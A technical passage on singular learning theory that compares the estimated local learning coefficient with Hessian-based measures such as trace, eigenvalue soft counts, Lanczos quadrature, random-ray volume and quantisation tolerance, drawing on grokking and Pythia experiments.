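The trace and $\hat\lambda$ followed each other closely until the end of grokking, both peaking before the network generalised and then falling. Once accuracy on training and new data had saturated, $\hat\lambda$ kept falling to a plateau, but the trace began to rise. The two measures therefore ranked the final network and a checkpoint just after grokking in opposite orders, with the final network having a lower $\hat\lambda$ but a higher trace.

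The agreement during grokking is stronger evidence than a shared downward trend, because both curves had to turn at about the same time. But short sampling chains may have contributed to this agreement. Each chain discarded 100 steps and recorded 600, with a step size of 0.0001, $t$ = 30 and γ = 5. At these settings, a flat direction needs around 2,000 steps to spread out. Its variance over the recorded steps averaged only about 18% of the equilibrium value, as if γ were 28. This low variance, like a strong pull, pushes the estimate towards a multiple of the trace. Longer chains could therefore have separated the two curves earlier.

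The paper describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with lower λ. Its formulas alone do not predict this fall. At this width, they give a λ of 80,896 for the generalising solution but at most $\tfrac12pK$, or about 27,100, for the memorising one. The memorising formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and counts only the output weights, so the two values are not directly comparable. The paper allows that the trained network may use only $K_{\text{eff}}$ distinct hidden units, in which case $K_{\text{eff}}$ would replace $K$ in the generalising formula. $K_{\text{eff}}$ would have to be below about a third of $K$ for the generalising λ to fall below the memorising maximum.

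### How the trace and the estimate can diverge

The paper on grokking concludes from the late rise in the trace that curvature alone is not a complete measure of complexity. That is true, as quartic directions show, but a disagreement between the trace and $\hat\lambda$ is not evidence for it, because the two can move in opposite directions on a purely quadratic loss when only the eigenvalues change.

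The spectra below are invented, but the thresholds γ/t come from the regression transformer and the grokking experiment. The last column is half the soft count of eigenvalues, the value an ideal sampler returns on a quadratic loss.

| Threshold | Checkpoint | Steep directions | Shallow directions | Trace | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier | 5 of curvature 40 | 200 of curvature 0.1 | 220 | 11.5 |
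| 1 | Later | 5 of curvature 20 | 400 of curvature 0.2 | 180 | 35.7 |
| 1/6 | Earlier | 10 of curvature 5 | 1,000 of curvature 0.05 | 100 | 120 |
| 1/6 | Later | 10 of curvature 10 | 1,000 of curvature 0.02 | 120 | 58 |

In the first pair of rows, the largest eigenvalue halves and the trace falls, while the estimate triples because more shallow directions have some curvature. This resembles the regression transformer after step 20,000. In the second pair, the steep directions sharpen while the shallow ones flatten, so the trace rises and the estimate falls, as happened late in the grokking runs.

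The paper's explanation of those late changes is of this second kind. It suggests that weight decay simplifies the network's internal representation while the directions still in use become sharper. If so, the change would appear in the full Hessian spectrum but not in the trace, because the trace sums the eigenvalues. The published trace curves cannot distinguish this from a change in higher-order growth.

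### Checkpoints that are not minima

Both the trace and $\hat\lambda$ are harder to interpret during training, because most checkpoints are not minima. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, which cancel positive ones in the trace. For example, the loss $x^2-y^2$ has trace 0 at the origin, although it curves in both directions. A network with 50 eigenvalues of 1 and 50 of −1 also has trace 0, which Hutchinson's estimator with 100 Gaussian vectors would estimate with a standard error of 1.4. If training then removes the negative curvature and leaves the positive eigenvalues unchanged, the trace rises to 50.

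Negative eigenvalues lower $\hat\lambda$ more than positive eigenvalues of the same size raise it. On a quadratic loss, a direction whose curvature is half the threshold γ/t adds 1/6, while one with the opposite curvature subtracts 1/2.

The previous section noted that a remaining slope lowers the estimate. Cai shows that this happens even without curvature, by working through an exactly linear loss, $L(w^*+u) = L(w^*) + g^\top u$, where $w^*$ is now any checkpoint and $g$ is the gradient there. The Hessian is zero. The sampler draws $u$ with density proportional to

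$$\exp\Bigl(-t\,g^\top u-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

which is a Gaussian with mean $-tg/\gamma$ and variance $1/\gamma$ in every direction. On average, the sampler moves downhill until the pull towards $w^*$ balances the slope. The average loss is then lower than at the checkpoint by $t\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, so

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{t^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

The slope also affects Imai's variance-based estimator, although that estimator needs no baseline loss. The sampled losses have variance $\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, which is multiplied by $t^2$, so the slope raises this estimate by $t^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, the same amount by which it lowers the estimate that uses a baseline loss.

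When the loss has both slope and curvature, Cai's quadratic formula can be written one direction at a time. With $g_i$ for the gradient along eigenvector $i$,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i\frac{th_i}{th_i+\gamma}\;-\;\frac12\sum_i\frac{t^2g_i^2\,(th_i+2\gamma)}{(th_i+\gamma)^2},$$

provided every $th_i+\gamma$ is positive. The first sum is the usual soft count and the second is the correction for slope. In a steep direction, the correction is about $tg_i^2/(2h_i)$, which is $t$ times the amount by which the loss could still fall there. At $t$ = 72,400 and γ = 100, a gradient component of 0.001 lowers the estimate by only 0.04 in a direction of curvature 1, compared with 52 in a flat direction.

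The sampler's settings therefore determine how much a remaining slope matters. A gradient of length 0.01 in flat directions lowers $\hat\lambda$ by about 5,200 at those settings, by 0.02 at equilibrium in the grokking experiment, and by less than 0.01 in the regression transformer. This may be why Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough. They regard the theoretical explanation as an open problem, and suggest that the estimate may describe a different loss function for which the current parameters are a critical point.

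The low $t$ and high γ that stabilize the estimate also make directions with curvature well below 1 contribute little to it, so it describes a coarser scale than λ does. Another remedy is to restrict the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, which removes the linear term without raising γ.

### Correcting for batch noise

The variance-based estimator also picks up the noise of evaluating the loss on small batches, multiplied by $t^2$. To measure and subtract this noise, Cai evaluates each sampled set of parameters on $N$ independent batches. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the average losses between parameter settings, and $s^2$ the variance between batches at the same setting, averaged over settings. The corrected estimate is

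$$t^2\Bigl(S^2-\frac{s^2}{N}\Bigr).$$

Averaging the loss at each setting over $N$ batches leaves noise with variance $s^2/N$, and the formula subtracts this variance. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the noise-free loss's variance along the path the sampler took, as long as the evaluation batches are independent of the batches that move the sampler. The correction does not remove errors from short chains, large steps or slope.

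In a test on the loss $u^2$, Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 and used 64 evaluations per setting at $t$ = 10,000. The noise should add 6.25 to an estimate that would otherwise be 0.55. The uncorrected estimate was 6.83, and the corrected estimate was 0.58.

The correction changed the apparent course of training in Cai's five digit classifiers. The table gives averages over the five networks.

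| Epoch | Test loss | Usual $\hat\lambda$ | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.094 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in every network while the corrected variance rose. The corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and then increased by 28% to 39%. The usual estimate rose over both intervals. The same networks therefore appear to become steadily simpler by the uncorrected variance, steadily more complex by the usual estimate, and first simpler and then more complex by the corrected variance.

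Cai repeated the measurement at four strengths of the pull and found the late rise in 19 of 20 cases. It is less certain that the rise reflects the shape of the loss around a minimum. When Cai subtracted the loss variation explained by the gradient at the checkpoint, the remainder rose in only two of the five networks at the main setting. The average change was −65, with a standard deviation of 119. Much of the increase came from the linear part and the remainder varying together, so Cai treats the corrected estimate as a diagnostic at a stated scale rather than a measurement of λ.

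A turning point in $\hat\lambda$ but not in the Hessian trace could come from the slope of the loss or from the estimator rather than from higher-order growth. In the grokking and natural-gradient experiments, this is a greater concern early in training than after the loss has settled.

### A fairer test of the Hessian

The fairest comparison would be between $\hat\lambda$ and half the soft count of Hessian eigenvalues, computed with the same $t$ and γ as the sampler. Unlike the trace, this quantity gives a predicted value for $\hat\lambda$, so the test would not have to rely on whether two curves have similar shapes.

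Muta and Imaizumi measured nearly everything this test requires, including all the eigenvalues, and they report the sampler's settings. One could therefore compare $2\hat\lambda$ with the soft count instead of the number of eigenvalues that look large. Another advantage is that their hand-built solutions output exactly zero, so the gradient is zero as well. For the small GELU network with two units at zero input weights, the soft count is at most 6, so the predicted estimate is at most 3. If the chains reached equilibrium, the three quartic directions could add up to about 0.75 to the estimate.

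For checkpoints taken during training, the prediction should include the slope correction from Cai's formula. If the chains are short, it should also account for their length. Researchers should leave out any checkpoint with an eigenvalue below −γ/t.

The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues would be an informative case, because the Hessian trace and $\hat\lambda$ moved in opposite directions for long periods. If the soft count followed $\hat\lambda$, the Hessian would contain the information and the trace would be the wrong summary of it. If the soft count followed the trace, higher-order growth would be the likely cause of the disagreement with $\hat\lambda$, provided slope and sampling error had been ruled out.

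At a single setting, that test could miss higher-order growth, because a strong pull suppresses it. With $t$ and γ both at 67, a quartic term $0.01w^4$ in each of 40,000 nearly flat directions would add at most about 18 to the estimate. Repeating the measurement with a weaker pull would help separate the two explanations. As γ fell, the soft count would continue to match $\hat\lambda$ if the loss were quadratic, but $\hat\lambda$ would increasingly exceed it if there were many quartic directions.

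## Costs in large models and cheaper substitutes for sampling

A soft count of Hessian eigenvalues predicts $\hat\lambda$ when the loss is quadratic over the region the sampler reaches. In a large network, the count is a practical substitute for sampling only if it takes less compute. The full Hessian is too large to store, but neither the trace nor the soft count requires it. For a network with 150 million parameters, the matrix would have $2.25\times10^{16}$ entries and fill about 90 petabytes at four bytes each.

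### Multiplying by the Hessian

Matrix-free methods use the Hessian only through products $Hv$ with chosen vectors $v$. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 that automatic differentiation can compute it for the price of a few ordinary gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a finite difference instead. For a vector $v$ of length 1 and a small step δ,

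$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\delta v)-\nabla L(w-\delta v)}{2\delta}.$$

Each product takes two gradient passes over the same data. When a large model is split across many GPUs, this formula lets each GPU shift its own parameters without collecting the rest.

If δ is too large, higher derivatives of the loss distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding error swamps the difference between the two gradients. For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev's analysis suggests a δ between 0.001 and 0.01. In their test on the 160-million-parameter Pythia language model, the largest eigenvalues stood out clearly for δ between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

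The finite difference equals the average of $Hv$ over the segment from $w-\delta v$ to $w+\delta v$, so higher-order terms in the loss affect it slightly. For the loss $w^4$, whose second derivative at the minimum is zero, the finite difference is $4\delta^2$. At δ = 0.001 this is 0.000004, below the lowest sampler threshold γ/t given earlier (0.000014), so in practice the method still treats a quartic direction as flat.

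### Traces and spectra from random vectors

Hutchinson's estimator, which the grokking experiment used, estimates the trace of $H$ with one Hessian-vector product per random vector $v$. The product $v_iv_j$ averages 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of $v^\top Hv$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. With finite differences, 100 vectors require 200 gradient passes.

Lanczos quadrature gets more out of each vector. It starts from a random vector of length 1 and multiplies it by $H$. It then removes from the result any component along the vectors it already has, rescales what is left to length 1, and multiplies again. After $m$ steps (here $m$ is not the multiplicity), the coefficients from this process form a small $m\times m$ matrix. Its eigenvalues $\vartheta_j$ stand in for groups of Hessian eigenvalues, and each comes with a weight $\omega_j$, the share of the starting vector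 that lies in that group. For any smooth function $f$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^d f(h_i) \approx d\sum_{j=1}^m \omega_j f(\vartheta_j).$$

Choosing $f(h)=h$ gives the trace, and choosing $f(h)=h/(h+\gamma/t)$ gives the soft count, half of which is the predicted $\hat\lambda$. One run gives the prediction for every $\gamma$ and $t$, because only $f$ depends on them.

The soft count needs surprisingly few steps. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, a standard bound on polynomial approximation implies that about

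$$1.5\sqrt{1+\frac{t\,h_{\max}}{\gamma}}$$

steps give the value for one starting vector to within 1%. In the three-group example from two sections ago, where the largest eigenvalue is about 725 times the threshold, that is 40 steps. The choice of starting vector adds a random error, with a relative size of at most $\sqrt{2/N}$ for a soft count of $N$. In the same example, it is about 4%. It shrinks as the count grows, so a large network may need only one vector.

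The rank, or number of non-zero eigenvalues, is much harder to estimate. As a rule of thumb, $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $h_{\max}/m^2$. Smaller non-zero eigenvalues can't be distinguished from zero, so they can't be counted reliably.

### Costs beside those of a sampling run

Hoogland and colleagues remark that $\hat\lambda$ scales better to large models than the full Hessian does. This is true if the method computes and stores every entry of the Hessian, but much less clear for matrix-free methods, where the compute per Hessian-vector product grows with model size in the same way as the compute per sampler step.

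As the eigenvalues spread out, the compute needed for sampling grows faster than the compute needed for Lanczos quadrature. A plain sampler uses one step size for steep and flat directions alike, so the number of steps it needs is roughly proportional to $t\,h_{\max}/\gamma$, while the number of Lanczos steps is roughly proportional to the square root of that quantity. In the three-group example, the sampler needs about 11,000 steps to come within 5% of equilibrium in the flattest directions, while the 40 Lanczos steps take 80 gradient passes. But a sampler step uses a small batch, whereas every Lanczos product must use the same, larger set of examples. The two methods use the same amount of compute when that set is about 140 times the size of the sampler's batch, or about 4,400 examples for batches of 32.

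Published sampling runs on language models are far shorter than 11,000 steps. For Pythia models with a billion parameters or more, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 26 million tokens per estimate. They used twice as many steps for smaller models. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, one estimate took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU.

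In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on a language model with 150 million non-embedding parameters. Each step computed a Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens, so one spectrum required 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the model was trained on. The method also became inaccurate after about 100 steps unless they kept all earlier vectors, which took up around 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs.

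A soft count does not need such depth. Granziol and Juarev report that one product for a 32-billion-parameter model took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, using 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Fifty products would take about eight minutes, or roughly one GPU-hour. That is less than the 3.5 GPU-hours for $\hat\lambda$ on a model a fifth the size, though the hardware and amounts of data differ. It is unclear whether 64 sequences are enough. In Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev found that the spectrum barely changed with 30 times as much data, but their smaller set already had about 1,000 examples.

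Estimating $\hat\lambda$ by sampling can take less compute than a soft count when chains run for a few hundred steps, but the soft count usually takes less when chains are long enough to reach equilibrium. Adaptive samplers narrow the gap. Compute alone therefore does not decide between the two. The better reason to sample is that the sampler evaluates the loss itself away from the minimum, so $\hat\lambda$ reflects growth in the loss that the Hessian does not capture.

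### Spectra of large language models

The largest model whose Hessian spectrum Granziol and Juarev estimated is OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They took only ten Lanczos steps, on sequences of 64 tokens. By the rule of thumb, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. The resulting estimate shows the steepest directions but gives almost no information about the near-zero eigenvalues that distinguish a singular model from a regular one.

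The spectrum also contained very large negative eigenvalues, which Granziol and Juarev take as a sign that the model had not memorised the text they tested it on. These eigenvalues also mean that the model was not at a minimum of the measured loss. If any eigenvalue lies below −γ/t, the soft count no longer predicts $\hat\lambda$.

Treating each layer separately could reduce the computation. Granziol and Juarev tested this shortcut by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by a version without the entries that link different layers. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the difference between the two products was on average 94% as large as the full-Hessian product. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, it was 121%, and the two products pointed in essentially unrelated directions.

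Ignoring the links between layers leaves the trace unchanged, because the trace uses only diagonal entries, but it can change the soft count. For example, a two-parameter Hessian with every entry equal to 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so at a very low threshold the count is 1. Without the off-diagonal entries, both eigenvalues are 1 and the count is 2. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, ignoring the links can raise the count but not lower it.

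Meterez and colleagues computed deeper spectra, reaching eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest, and found no gap that could serve as a cutoff for counting. In the tail, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix (the approximation to the Hessian built from first derivatives of the outputs) fell roughly as $1/i$. The Hessian's eigenvalues fell more slowly, roughly as $i^{-0.65}$.

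Such a tail makes the soft count depend heavily on the threshold. As a rough illustration, if $h_i = h_{\max}/i$ held for all 168 million parameters, embeddings included, a threshold at a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue would give a soft count of about 12,000. Only 6% of that count would come from eigenvalues above the threshold. A threshold ten times lower would raise the count to about 97,000. At the higher threshold, the strong-pull formula, which uses only the trace, would give about 19,500. That is roughly 60% too high, but much closer than any estimate of the rank could be. The measured spectra have a separate group of large eigenvalues, so the real figures would differ.

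### A trace from gradients alone

For models that predict probabilities, one can sometimes estimate the trace without any Hessian products. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, do this for fine-tuned language models. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to token $k$ in some context. The Hessian of the loss on that token is

$$-\nabla^2\log p_k = -\frac{\nabla^2p_k}{p_k} + (\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^\top.$$

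Now average over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so that token $k$ has weight $p_k$. The weights cancel the denominators in the first term and leave $-\sum_k\nabla^2p_k$. This is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The trace of the second term is the squared length of a gradient, so the trace of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\log p_k\rVert^2.$$

Each sample takes one backward pass, and O'Neill and colleagues used 64 samples per model. They report around $10^8$ trainable parameters. That is the right scale for their LoRA runs, which freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to them.

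Strictly, this average is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian trace only at a perfect fit. O'Neill and colleagues state this condition and treat their figure as a measure of flatness rather than exact curvature. In LoRA runs, the trained update is a product of two matrices, so the trace also depends on how those matrices are scaled, as it does on the scaling of $a$ and $b$ in $(ab-1)^2$.

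They then tested whether flatter models perform better. Among fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, lower validation loss went with higher quality on the target task, but the trace did not reliably predict quality among models with equal loss. The trace was somewhat better at predicting how much of its general instruction-following ability a model retained, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across eight checkpoints trained with two optimisers.

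The gradient-only version, like any other trace, cannot detect quartic growth. At a perfect fit, a direction in which the loss grows like $w^4$ changes the probabilities only at second order, so that direction contributes nothing to the gradient.

### A quadratic model that predicts training

Training experiments by Meterez and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a quadratic describes a language model's loss. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth on an approximate loss, keeping the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. They then evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss.

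One approximation replaces the network's outputs with linear functions of the parameters but keeps the cross-entropy loss. A second also expands that loss to second order, which gives a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The table shows how long the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the full training run. The longest possible window is 10% of the run.

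| Batch size | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% | From 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

In runs that gradually lowered the learning rate, the quadratic approximation worked well late in training but poorly before that. When Meterez and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant and averaged the parameters, the approximations followed the true loss very poorly. The late success may therefore come partly from small steps, which keep the parameters close to the point of expansion.

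A quadratic model can predict training accurately and still get the volume of low-loss parameters wrong, because training follows one path, while volume depends on how far the parameters can move in every direction. Suppose a loss has 1,000 directions $u_i$ that contribute $\tfrac12u_i^2$ each and 100,000 directions $v_j$ that contribute $v_j^4$ each. If training starts with every $v_j$ at zero, the gradient never moves them, so a quadratic model predicts the run perfectly. That model's λ is half the rank of the Hessian, or 500, but the true λ is 500 + 25,000 = 25,500.

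Both approximations also exclude higher-order growth by construction, because they make the outputs linear in the parameters. Any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order then leaves them unchanged at every distance. Near every finite minimum, the approximate loss therefore grows quadratically in $r$ directions and is exactly flat in any other directions, which gives λ = $r/2$. The approximation can predict training even though it omits the residual function.

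The 10% criterion is also loose for sampling. At $t$ ≈ 72,400, higher-order terms that add 250 to $\hat\lambda$ raise the average sampled loss by only about 0.0035. If training lowered the loss by 0.05 over some window, an error of 0.0035 would meet the criterion.

### Volume along random rays

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate a volume directly, at one fixed tolerance. They usually measure how far a network's predictions diverge from those of the trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and set the tolerance ε at 0.01. They compute the volume in these steps:

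1. Draw a random direction from the trained parameters.
2. Find by binary search the distance $\rho$ at which the divergence reaches ε. This takes only forward passes.
3. Repeat for, say, 100 or 1,000 directions, average $\rho^d$, and multiply by the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions.

Some directions never reach the tolerance, which would make the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the parameters by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise training. The weighted volume is the probability that a random initialisation falls in the neighbourhood. They estimate this probability at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for the 31-million-parameter Pythia model.

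The average of $\rho^d$ has the correct expected value, but a realistic number of samples almost always falls far short of it. In millions of dimensions, a few exceptionally long rays account for nearly all the volume, and random draws miss them. On a quadratic loss, a typical random direction has a curvature close to the average eigenvalue, $\operatorname{Tr}(H)/d$. Nearly every sample therefore returns

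$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{2\varepsilon d}{\operatorname{Tr}(H)}.$$

The basic estimator in effect measures the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, but the true volume depends on their product, and so on their geometric mean. Suppose half the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.0001. Their average is about 0.5 and their geometric mean is 0.01. With 31 million parameters, the estimate of the volume would be too small by about 26 million orders of magnitude.

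Scherlis and Belrose reduce this bias by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They could do this with the diagonal of the Hessian, or with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. On a quadratic loss, an exact diagonal correction replaces the average eigenvalue with the geometric mean of the diagonal entries. The result is closer to the truth, but still an underestimate when the Hessian has large off-diagonal entries.

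Surprisingly, using the full curvature matrix hardly helped in their small test network, while using only its diagonal helped a lot. They suggest that the locally flattest directions may not quite line up with the longest directions of the neighbourhood, which can happen when a valley curves. In the earlier example $(a+b^2)^2$, a line along the flat eigenvector leaves the valley after a short distance.

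A curved valley causes another error, because the method counts only points that a straight line can reach without exceeding the tolerance. For $(a+b^2)^2$, these points extend only to $|b|$ of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and their area shrinks as $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. Even with perfect sampling, the method would therefore give an exponent of 3/4, while the whole valley has λ = 1/2.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for Pythia-31M, the estimated volume grew roughly as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, as in a regular model. They attribute the difference from published values of λ to their use of KL divergence or to the Gaussian weighting. But the weighting should lower the exponent, because directions whose width it limits stop widening as the tolerance grows. The sampling bias is a simpler explanation. A typical random ray has a component along some curved direction, so the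 search ends at a radius $\rho$ that grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $\rho^d$ grows as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, even if the Hessian has rank 1.

The binary search uses the real function at a finite distance, so it keeps any higher-order growth along each ray. But it loses most of what λ measures, because steep directions stop the ray before flat ones matter. It may still rank networks usefully. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added incentive to fail on held-out images. The second had the smaller estimated volume, as they expected of a network that generalises badly. They also propose a slower check that runs SGLD at a series of values of $t$ and adds up the results to obtain a volume.

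### Probing only the steepest directions

In *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026) study how the loss around a trained network changes when the training set grows by one example. Because random perturbations of the weights lie mostly in directions that barely affect the loss, they perturb the network only along the $D$ eigenvectors with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. They do not measure the estimated local learning coefficient, $\hat\lambda$.

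The test model was a transformer with 107 million parameters. Finding the top 45 eigenvectors took 17.5 seconds. Estimating the squared change in loss from random perturbations then took 2.2 seconds, while a formula based on a quadratic approximation took about 0.0001 seconds. For small perturbations, using only the 45 eigenvector directions gave nearly the same result as perturbing all the parameters.

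That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because as the noise shrinks, both measurements approach the squared change in loss at the trained parameters, whichever directions one perturbs. At a noise level of σ = 0.01, the two measurements no longer agreed, and the result depended on $D$.

Sampling only along the top Hessian eigenvectors is a poor way to reduce the computation needed to estimate λ. On a quadratic loss, a sampler confined to $D$ directions gives an estimate of at most $D/2$. In the three-group example, the ten steepest directions contribute 5 of the total 251. A restricted sampler that evaluated the true loss would include higher-order growth in those directions, but this hardly affects λ because curvature dominates there. It would miss quartic growth in the flat directions.

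Kiselev and Grabovoy's check of the quadratic approximation is more informative. They added noise of equal scale σ to all parameters and compared the true change in loss with the second-order prediction. The error stayed low up to about σ = 0.001 and then rose sharply. In the Pythia experiments, γ was 300, which lets a sampler at equilibrium spread by $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058, in a flat direction. The models differ and short chains may not spread that far, but a gap of nearly sixty-fold is still a reason to doubt that a quadratic fitted at the minimum stays accurate over the region a sampler explores.

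### Tolerance to rounding

Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, gives a measure of complexity that engineers often compute anyway. Urdshals and colleagues limited each weight to a range from $-c$ to $c$ and rounded it to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. They chose $c$ to keep the loss as low as possible, then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They did this for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

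Within each model, the number of grid intervals needed grew almost linearly with $\hat\lambda$. The linear fits, which left out some checkpoints, had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues approximated weight matrices by ones of lower rank, models with a higher $\hat\lambda$ mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the relation flattened out late in training. Removing attention heads gave curves too uneven to compare with $\hat\lambda$.

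A high $R^2$ within one training run is easy to get, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. In all but the smallest models, $\hat\lambda$ rose smoothly with training time, and plotting the required grid against the training step gave similar curves. A harder test would compare models of the same size and training length that differ in $\hat\lambda$.

Urdshals and colleagues explain the relation by volume. If a grid cell has to be no larger than the region with loss below ε, the bits needed per parameter are approximately

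$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

This argument is meant for small ε. At the experiments' tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm equals 1 and λ is at most $d/2$, so the formula allows at most half a bit per parameter, less than any grid can use. The formula also leaves out the constant in the volume law, which in a regular model contains the curvatures. Finally, the formula predicts that the number of bits grows linearly with λ, but in the experiments it was the number of intervals that grew linearly, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that number.

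Curvature offers another explanation. Rounding to a grid of spacing $s$ shifts each weight by a roughly random amount with variance $s^2/12$. On a quadratic loss, the average rise is therefore

$$\frac{s^2}{24}\operatorname{Tr}(H),$$

so rounding tolerance would measure the trace. The Pythia estimates could be close to the trace too. They used $t$ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to count half. If nearly all curvatures were far below that, $\hat\lambda$ would be about a twentieth of the trace at equilibrium.

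If both quantities simply followed the trace, the amount of Gaussian noise that raises the loss by 0.5 should track $\hat\lambda$ just as well. Urdshals and colleagues found a more complicated relation, which is evidence against this explanation. They think it reflects the changing size of the weights during training. Noise proportional to each weight gave the expected trend more clearly. The number of grid intervals also measures precision relative to the size of the weights, which may be why it tracks $\hat\lambda$ so well.

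Higher-order growth in the loss also affects how coarsely weights can be rounded. Suppose the Hessian trace is 100 and another 100,000 directions contribute $w^4$ each. A loss rise of 0.5 then allows a spacing of 0.14, compared with 0.35 without the quartic terms. A trace of about 650 with no quartic growth would also give 0.14, so distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the spacing at more than one tolerance $\varepsilon$. This works because the permitted spacing grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on a quadratic loss and as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ on a quartic one.
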